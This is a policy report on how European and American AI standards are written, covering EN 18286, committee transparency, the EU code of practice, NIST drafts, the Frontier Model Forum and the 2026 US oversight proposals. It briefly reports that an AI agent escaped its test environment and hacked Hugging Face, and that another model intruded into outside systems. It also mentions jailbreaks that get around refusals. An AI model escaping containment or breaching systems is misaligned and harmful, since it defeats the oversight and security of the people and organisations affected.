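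A company that makes hiring software could meet a literal reading of the testing item with a page saying that it tests its product once a year. A management standard also requires evidence that the company does what the page says. Typically, the company must name the person in charge of each procedure, keep the results, audit its own staff and correct what the audits find. EN 18286 follows this pattern, with requirements for setting up, running, maintaining and continually improving a quality management system, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from BSI, Britain's standards body. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the committee closely, explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the legal requirements, whereas an ordinary quality standard would be more concerned with satisfying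 customers.

Like the aviation industry's ARP4754, EN 18286 sets rules for how a company works but does not limit how often its product may be wrong. The Commission has asked for separate standards on accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight, among other subjects. Without them, an auditor can check that a company tested its hiring software on schedule but has no agreed way to judge whether the results were good enough.

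ISO and the IEC had already published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and companies including Amazon and Anthropic are certified as following it. EU policy is to use international standards where they fit, and adopting this one would have saved time. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differed from the Act's.

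ISO standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the organisation. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to one in 50 applicants. The bank might reasonably accept the small loss of business, but a family that cannot buy a home loses much more. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess their systems' effects on individuals and society, but gives them more freedom than the Act does in deciding how to respond. That freedom makes sense for a voluntary certificate, but less so for a standard that shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

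The Commission's refusal is evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which industry gets a text it already uses accepted as law. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, also helped write EN 18286 from the beginning. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC welcomed the standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

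### Three years and five months for one standard

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. Its review in February 2025 found that parts of the drafts had the wrong level of technical detail and that it was unclear how the drafts fitted together. It issued a revised request in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2026, according to the committee secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). But the rules for Annex III systems were due to start that month, so even standards that met the deadline would have left companies no time to apply them.

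The secretariat said the work was delayed because it was complex and the first of its kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never written a standard. Smith adds that the Commission had asked for standards on subjects that had no agreed good practice. Delay is also common in European standards work. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade, and makers of radio equipment waited until 2025 for harmonised standards on some of their cybersecurity duties.

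In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed draft AI standards to skip the final vote if the national bodies responded favourably at the enquiry, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition.

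These measures set off a dispute among the members. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance, and sees them as reflecting a real conflict between meeting the law's deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

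Postponing the comments is the more serious of the two measures. Most standards are written by a few people anyway, and others could still comment on what the small group wrote. American committees under ANSI's rules have to respond to objections before approving a standard. Under the European shortcut, a standard could give companies a presumption of conformity before the committee had answered the objections to it. Groups without a vote would lose the most, since written comments are one of their few ways to change a text.

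EN 18286 did not take the shortcut. Its enquiry opened at the end of October 2025, and the national bodies' formal vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to the catalogue entry in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the Commission cited it. That was three years and five months after the original request, about as long as the American grid industry spent on its latest physical-security standard.

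A week later, the October 21, 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) described the rest of the set as still unfinished. The boards had wanted the standards by the end of 2026.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed to change the Act's timetable in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under its proposal, the rules for high-risk systems would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and kept the latest dates:

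| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first group of rules would have started. It gives the late standards as one reason for the change. Another is that many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

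Fixed dates are the better choice. If the start of the rules had depended on the standards, companies that wanted more time would have had a reason to drag out the drafting, at least until the latest date arrived. Offshore drillers gained years in a similar way when their regulator agreed to let API write a standard first. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Their complaint was reasonable, because without standards each company would have had to work out alone how to prove that it met the law. There is no public evidence that any company slowed the committee on purpose, but the committee's minutes are not public, so outsiders would be unlikely to know.

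The postponement delays protection for people these systems assess. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, discrimination and data-protection law will apply, but the Act's requirements on data and human oversight will not.

The high-risk standards do not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relies on a code of practice written outside the committees.

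### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the field has seen. Its size gives it expertise that a small agency could not hire, but it also brought in the newcomers who slowed the committee down.

The share of experts who work for industry is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55 percent of the 143 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. Microsoft and IBM had four each. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025.

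Both figures could be roughly right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with the companies, but a self-employed consultant might answer a questionnaire as an independent. The Observatory's 55 percent majority was about 79 of 143 people, so reclassifying eight consultants would have made it a minority. The questionnaire also counted only people who answered it. Its results are on a platform that requires a CEN-CENELEC login, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied or how they described themselves.

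The Commission could not settle the matter either. It told the Ombudsman that it held no official figures and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In its earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had answered a question about whether such secrecy allowed democratic control by pointing to a code of conduct. The code supports transparency in principle, but asks participants not to reveal who other participants are, or whom they work for, when using information from outside the official minutes. The people who later investigated the boiler case at least knew who employed Hardin, whereas here the public would not know whose employer to look into.

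The number of experts on the committee is a poor measure of voting power, because individual experts do not vote on the final text. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Companies therefore cannot vote directly, but they could still place experts on several national committees, a tactic that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described.

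The consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups that EU law recognises in standards work do not vote either. They have some influence inside JTC 21, though, and more than consumers have had at NERC. The small-business group leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the inclusiveness group.

Money is part of the reason. On average, the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, and the small-business group received €1.65 million for specific projects. These sums cover all their standards work, from toys to cement. The Commission's evaluation found that the groups still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people with the right skills. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

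### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which would mean publishing working documents and members' affiliations, and requiring consultants to name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The Commission gave two main arguments against the idea. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and it argued that the same rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with "much needed technical industry expertise". It also argued that publishing minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own these documents and sell the finished standards.

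The first argument is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but not a reason to hide the conflicts. An expert from Microsoft could take part under a public label, as members of American interest categories do. The second argument is stronger for draft texts than for a list of members, because the standards bodies later sell the texts but not the list. Some experts might speak less freely if their employers' names were public, but JTC 21 has a weaker case for secrecy than INPO because it writes texts with legal force.

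CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But the newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), tells readers in its December 2025 issue that all ongoing projects are confidential and that they should ask their national standards body for details.

Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. The decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their texts meaningfully, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. The decision does not show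 that the committee was balanced, since neither the Commission nor the public has the figures needed to judge that.

### Should engineers decide what is fair?

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory calls the Commission's decision to delegate public policy to a private body "deeply problematic" because the standards deal with fundamental rights, fairness and bias (quoted in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*). Vranken also calls this a first, which is a slight overstatement, because the Commission cited a standard on making websites usable for disabled people in 2018. Accessibility is easier to specify, though, since engineers can check whether a blind person's screen reader can read a page.

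Fairness is harder. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that picks all the qualified applicants and no others makes no mistakes, but it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, which fails the American four-fifths rule of thumb. To select 50 of each, it would have to turn down ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. An engineer can measure both outcomes but has no technical way to choose between them. The right choice may depend on why fewer of the women were qualified and whether the employer's definition of "qualified" was fair.

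Under the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include tests that show compliance in a way others can verify, and avoid interpreting the law. The committee cannot easily do all of this for a question like the one above. Setting a numerical limit on the gap between men and women would mean interpreting the law, but without a limit, companies can choose a measure that makes their product look good.

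The best solution is probably for the standard to require companies to measure and record several kinds of gap, and leave judges and regulators to decide which gaps are unlawful. This gives companies less certainty than they want, but it fits European discrimination law, under which a court can accept an unequal result if the employer had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means.

Defenders of the method can point out that elected politicians wrote the Act's goals, and that companies may meet them without following the standards. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's requirements, so an applicant can still sue for discrimination over software that follows every standard. And if nobody wrote a standard, each company would decide for itself what counted as fair, with even less scrutiny. These are good reasons to have a standard, but not to let a confidential committee write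 the parts that depend on values. The Commission could write those parts as common specifications and leave subjects such as logging and cybersecurity to JTC 21. Article 41 lets it write common specifications when standards neglect fundamental rights, which suggests that legislators saw the problem, but the article treats this as a remedy for failure and not as a way to divide the work from the start.

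### Part of EU law

A dispute over crushed rock helped clarify the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction used the rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and walls later cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and the case depended partly on an Irish version of a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a text.

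In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard. Such a standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The court relied on the Commission's control of the process, which includes requesting the standard, monitoring the work closely and deciding whether to cite it. The reasoning resembles the American private nondelegation doctrine. An earlier ruling, *Meroni* (1958), also limits how much discretion EU institutions can hand to private bodies. Critics of the AI standards can argue that choices about fairness go beyond that limit, but the court has not ruled on the point.

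After *James Elliott*, harmonised standards were part of EU law but still not free to read. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four of them, three on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they were part of EU law and people must be able to learn what the law requires.

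EN 18286 has been in that position since its citation. Germany's DIN (2026) lists its edition from €149.80, but anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for the text. The Commission argues that the ruling does not apply before citation, because a draft has no legal effect, and that it must therefore refuse requests for drafts and minutes. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission, Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to those documents. On the Commission's view, people who did not take part in the enquiry get a right to read the text only once it is too late to change it.

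ISO and the IEC challenged the Commission in the EU's General Court in December 2024 over access to harmonised standards based on their own. The case matters for AI because JTC 21 is developing some of its standards, including one on logging, jointly with ISO and the IEC.

### The same dispute in American courts

Public.Resource.Org had already spent years in court in the United States. In 2013 ASTM, NFPA and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued it for posting their standards, including many that federal and state rules cite. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting the cited standards without charge was fair use, an exception to copyright. The standards bodies had argued that free copies would ruin their sales. The court noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years and that the standards bodies had produced no economic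 analysis showing harm.

Other American courts have reached similar results for different reasons. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit sided with a man who had posted the building codes of two small Texas towns, ruling that once a town adopts a model code, copyright no longer protects it as a statement of the law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Georgia could not hold copyright in the official notes to its laws, but that case concerned work done for legislators and did not settle the status of private standards. In 2024 a trial judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, which posts building codes, to take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit continued, even though UpCodes, unlike Public.Resource.Org, is a business.

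The European ruling obliges the Commission to hand over a cited standard on request, but the court did not decide whether the standard keeps its copyright, so a person who receives a copy may not be free to post it. The Washington ruling lets a non-profit post the text for everyone, but does not oblige any agency to post it. American readers may therefore depend on a volunteer to post the text, or on standards bodies' own reading rooms, which the Pro Codes Act would encourage.

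The loss of sales is a weaker objection to free publication where the public already pays for some of the work. The Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards, and its grants can cover secretariats and outside experts. A grant large enough to replace the lost sales would let them publish the AI standards for free, but they would then depend more on the Commission, which judges their drafts.

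## Three ways of drafting AI standards outside the committees

JTC 21 took more than three years to get one standard from request to citation. Over roughly the same period, the EU, the US government and the leading AI developers each tried writing AI standards without starting in a committee. The EU had outside experts write a code of practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the US Commerce Department, writes first drafts for committees to finish. The developers write shared practices through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum.

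| | EU code of practice | NIST "zero drafts" | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | 13 experts appointed by the EU's AI Office | NIST staff, then a standards committee | The Forum's staff and member companies |
| Pace | Finished in just over 11 months | 17 months to the first full draft | 23 briefs and reports in under three years |
| Who can comment | About 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for developers | Anyone | Members and invited experts; the public on the newest text |
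| Force | Voluntary, but an approved way to show compliance with the AI Act | None unless a committee adopts the text and a law or agency uses it | None |

### How the EU's code came together

The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice explains how. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, called for participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session that September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing,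 but they had no vote.

Drafts followed in November, December and March. In each round, the model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what someone said but not who said it. The other participants received only high-level minutes. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The process was probably fast in large part because there was no vote. The chairs could hear an objection and move on, while a consensus committee would have had to negotiate.

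### One commitment: outside testers

The code's safety chapter requires a company to have qualified outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists what these evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a model that refuses to help design a weapon may still be able to, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

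The company can skip the outside test if it searched properly and found nobody qualified, or if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already shown to be acceptable. For the search, the code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A company that still finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company makes the safety comparison itself and has to justify it in a report to the AI Office.

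*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Act itself does not require outside evaluation. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement from their AI safety law after fierce opposition, and California's added one to their law but later removed it. Illinois kept its requirement. The EU's experts secured a safeguard that legislators in New York and California had given up. This is good evidence that developers did not control the code, but it also supports the complaint that the experts went further than the legislators who wrote the Act.

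### What changed between drafts, and who blamed lobbying

Earlier drafts attached performance indicators to the commitments so that outsiders could measure progress. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out. Its chairs wrote that they had strengthened the reporting duties instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. The third draft also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider.

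The final code names four risks that always need attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But each signatory decides whether any of those is serious enough to count as systemic. The final code has ten safety commitments, down from 16 in the third draft, partly because some were merged.

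In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which also complained about JTC 21, and the German group LobbyControl argued that the private workshops had given developers better access than anyone else and that this had weakened the text. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested against making the assessment of risks to rights optional.

The unequal access is documented, but its effect is harder to establish because the workshop rules prevent anyone from matching a deleted sentence to the company that asked for its deletion. The chairs also wanted a shorter code that small providers could follow, which gave them another reason to cut text. There is less evidence here than in the stock-options dispute.

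### Who signed, and what signing does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, a criticism that has some merit, at least on outside testing.

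A company that follows the code does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but it does get an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Other companies must show compliance in another way, ideally by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and each company decides whether to sign an updated version, so the AI Office would need the companies' agreement to hold them to a stricter code.

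Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 providers (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, takes the requests to mean that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. On that reading, the code also sets the standard for companies that rejected it.

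The first serious test concerns two incidents last summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, says the EU AI Office asked about outside evaluation as well as security, and that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies for more detail. It also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups ask the Commission to go on to evaluations and fines where necessary, and complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

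Much of that dependence comes from the code itself, which requires each company to write its own safety framework, including the level of risk it will accept. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and proposes a public classification of the choices companies make, such as when to stop testing. Although the independent experts wrote the procedure, the developers still set the thresholds that constrain them, and these are the most important numbers. This was perhaps unavoidable in 2025, when no one had well-tested thresholds to offer.

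Other wording is still being settled. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the commitment on who inside a company answers for risk. The study includes a detailed checklist for one measure because that measure was the least clear part of the commitment.

### Do appointed experts have a mandate?

Nobody elected the 13 people who wrote the code, and the European Parliament did not vote on it. The usual reply is that officials chose the experts and then approved their work. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, judged the code adequate on August 1, 2025. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

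The reply is only partly convincing. Officials had followed the drafting throughout, and the chairs briefed the AI Board between rounds, so the approval was more than a formality. But it came three weeks after the final text and one day before the Act's rules for these models took effect. Refusing would have left companies with legal duties and no agreed way to meet them. Such approval can give the experts authority to fill in technical details, but it is a weaker basis for adding a duty that legislators had left out. A vote by the member states, as with common specifications, would have been a better way to add one.

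The code compares well with JTC 21 on openness, because anyone can read it for free and find out who wrote it. Several of the developers that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees found largely absent from formal committees also joined the drafting process and signed the code.

### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to make consensus standards faster to write and easier for outsiders to influence. NIST asks the public which subjects matter, publishes an outline and then a draft, and revises the draft after comments. It will then give the result to a private standards body as a proposal. NIST calls these texts "zero drafts" because they come before a committee's first draft.

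According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST offered four subjects for its pilot and took up two: how developers should document their models and datasets for the public, and how to test and evaluate AI systems. The other two, labelling AI-generated content and common terms for the parts of an AI system, may return if NIST extends the pilot.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which came out in July, is the only full draft so far. It offers templates that list information developers should or could publish. Comments closed on September 16, and NIST says the next revision may be the last. The testing draft was still an outline when NIST last updated its project page at the end of July.

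NIST needed 17 months to publish a first version of one text, longer than the EU took to finish a whole code. If NIST handed over the documentation draft at the end of 2026 and the committee then took ISO's usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. NIST hopes to shorten this by submitting texts at an advanced stage, but no committee has received one yet, so nobody knows whether a good first draft saves time or leads to more disagreement among members.

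The pilot also leaves out the hardest questions. NIST picks subjects with a solid body of research, and its testing draft will set out a general approach without specific methods. The draft would give a regulator terms for discussing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but no test for it. This limit is sensible for a consensus standard, because a committee that fixed a test too early might have to defend it for years after researchers had found a better one.

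NIST's method protects better against capture at the start than at the end. Comments are public record, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with what NIST changed, which was impossible with the EU's workshops. Companies also have to argue against a public agency's text instead of writing the first draft themselves. But the committee can rewrite any part of NIST's draft, and NIST expects changes. The public might also have to pay for the finished standard, even though the draft was free. The standard would bind nobody until a law or agency used it, though the 1995 act that tells agencies to prefer consensus standards would make that easier.

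### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to publish guidelines for managing the models' risks, have a safety process that can delay a release, and promise funding for at least three years. These conditions keep out companies with no safety record, as well as universities, customers and campaigners, who can advise the Forum but cannot join it. Members do not have to accept outside rules. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU's code. xAI signed the code's safety chapter but was not among the six members in the Forum's 2025 report.

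The Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications* page. They cover subjects such as tests for biological risk, the security of AI agents and the use of outside assessors. Its newest text, from November, is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The scale scores how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December 21.

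The Forum is best at this work. Its members see attacks on their own models that no outsider sees, and in March 2025 they agreed to share information about those attacks. Four of the five technical reports came out between April and August 2025, a much faster pace than JTC 21 or NIST has managed.

The drawback is that the people who write the practices work for the companies that will follow them. A shared text can end up requiring only what every member already does, which is the complaint the oil spill commission heard about API. Unlike API, the Forum does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, but its members lobby for themselves. Five of the six people on its board at the end of 2025 had jobs in policy, public affairs or responsible AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The chief executives on INPO's board, by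 contrast, can order a plant to change. The Forum had only $3 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year. It does not need INPO's budget because it inspects nobody, but without inspections outsiders cannot tell from its work whether members do what its papers recommend.

No regulator appears to have adopted a Forum text. The Forum has commented on NIST's testing outline, answered questions from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Its members' practices have been adopted more widely than its papers. CSIS found that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, above all publishing a safety framework. This could be because the companies had found a sensible practice or because legislators could pass only what the companies would tolerate, and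 the evidence fits both explanations.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) could also give the Forum's papers some legal weight, even if nobody cites them. Its safety chapter often requires signatories to use at least the "state of the art", and the leading developers do much of the research that defines it. If the AI Office has to decide whether a company's jailbreak testing is good enough, a rating scale that all the main developers use would be an obvious benchmark, although the public had no say in who wrote it.

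## The American proposals of 2026: who would hold the pen

The United States has no federal law that sets out how to test a frontier model. In 2026 three leading AI companies, an advocacy group, the Treasury Department and members of both parties in Congress proposed ways to fill that gap. Most wanted someone outside the company to check its most capable models. They disagreed about who should write the standards for those checks.

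### Voluntary review, improvised restrictions

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary review of new models before release. According to Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), developers are to tell the government about models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security, and give it early access to them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic soon argued that the order should go further. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

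The government went beyond voluntary review. In June, American export-control measures forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline temporarily. OpenAI made major changes to its newest model, Sol, at the government's request. These details come from Yang's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Both companies thought the measures too heavy for the actual risk, and technology executives complained that officials applied them inconsistently and without explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants much stricter rules than the companies do, similarly objected in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was blocking releases "based on unspecified criteria".

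These restrictions gave both sides a reason to want written standards. Without them, companies don't know what they will be tested on, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. But the administration did not want a formal system. In early July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that it would not require licences for AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

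The government's own testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates some models before release, but only by agreement with their developers, and no statute establishes the centre. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Several of the larger plans depend on CAISI, or something like it, becoming much stronger.

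### Following one model through the plans

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can give an amateur expert-level help with making a pathogen, and that its safeguards block most but not all such requests. The plans differ on who would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day of the executive order. Under the plan, CAISI would write the standards for technical assessments, certify private assessors and, once it had enough staff, test the most capable models before release. It could report that the safeguards against pathogen requests were too weak and recommend better ones, but the developer could still release the model as long as it published the findings and its response.

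Congress would also give CAISI a deadline for each test. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The toy law has a similar default. A tight budget for CAISI could end the checks without any legislator having to vote against them. OpenAI would address this by building up the agency before giving it the job. CAISI would get permanent legal status, classified computers, a director who reports to a cabinet member, and the flexible hiring rules that the government used for its chip-subsidy programme. Once the federal system was in place, it would override state laws on the same risks.

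*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds and organisations to do the assessments. The same is true of every plan here, though it matters most for those that give a public agency new duties.

Anthropic's plan (Anthropic, 2026) followed eight days later. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would write its own safety framework, test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, and publish a report on those risks at least every six months. It would also have to bring in at least one outside evaluator, who would see the full report, question the company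 and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

A government agency would then read these documents. Anthropic lists powers that legislators could give the agency, from fines to a ban on new models until the company corrects the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. It also lists optional safeguards against overreach. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the company or the evaluator that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

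If Congress adopted that safeguard, the outside evaluator would effectively decide the pathogen case. When the developer and its evaluator both judged the risk acceptable, government scientists who disagreed would have no power to intervene. Companies would then have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic foresees this and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It would also like a government agency to eventually be able to do the evaluations itself.

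The Institute for Security and Technology compares this plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison fits the power to keep a model off the market better than the writing of standards. The FAA defines how unlikely a catastrophic failure must be and decides which methods of proof it will accept. Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would first choose its own methods, though the agency could write rules on how to carry out the law.

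Google's plan, also from June, would create a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. AI companies would fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. The FARO would set standards, borrowing where it could from bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and ISO, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Until it had its own standards, each developer would write a framework, and a professional audit firm would check once a year that the developer had followed it. In the pathogen example, the auditor would check whether the company had run the tests it promised. A company that followed a framework allowing weak safeguards would pass. The company could also fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google expects auditors to judge the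 substance of the frameworks once the FARO has adopted standards for it.

Google lists precedents for the FARO, but some fit better than others. The American Medical Association is a voluntary society, and state boards license doctors. FINRA and NERC, which sets standards for the electric grid, are closer to the FARO, but their supervisors have more power than the "ultimate veto" Google mentions. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, and FERC can order NERC to write a new one.

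Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a tougher version in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He also starts from FINRA and expects industry to provide most of the money, but he wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. The body would test the models themselves, together with federal agencies and national laboratories. Its benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and it might revise the benchmarks every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

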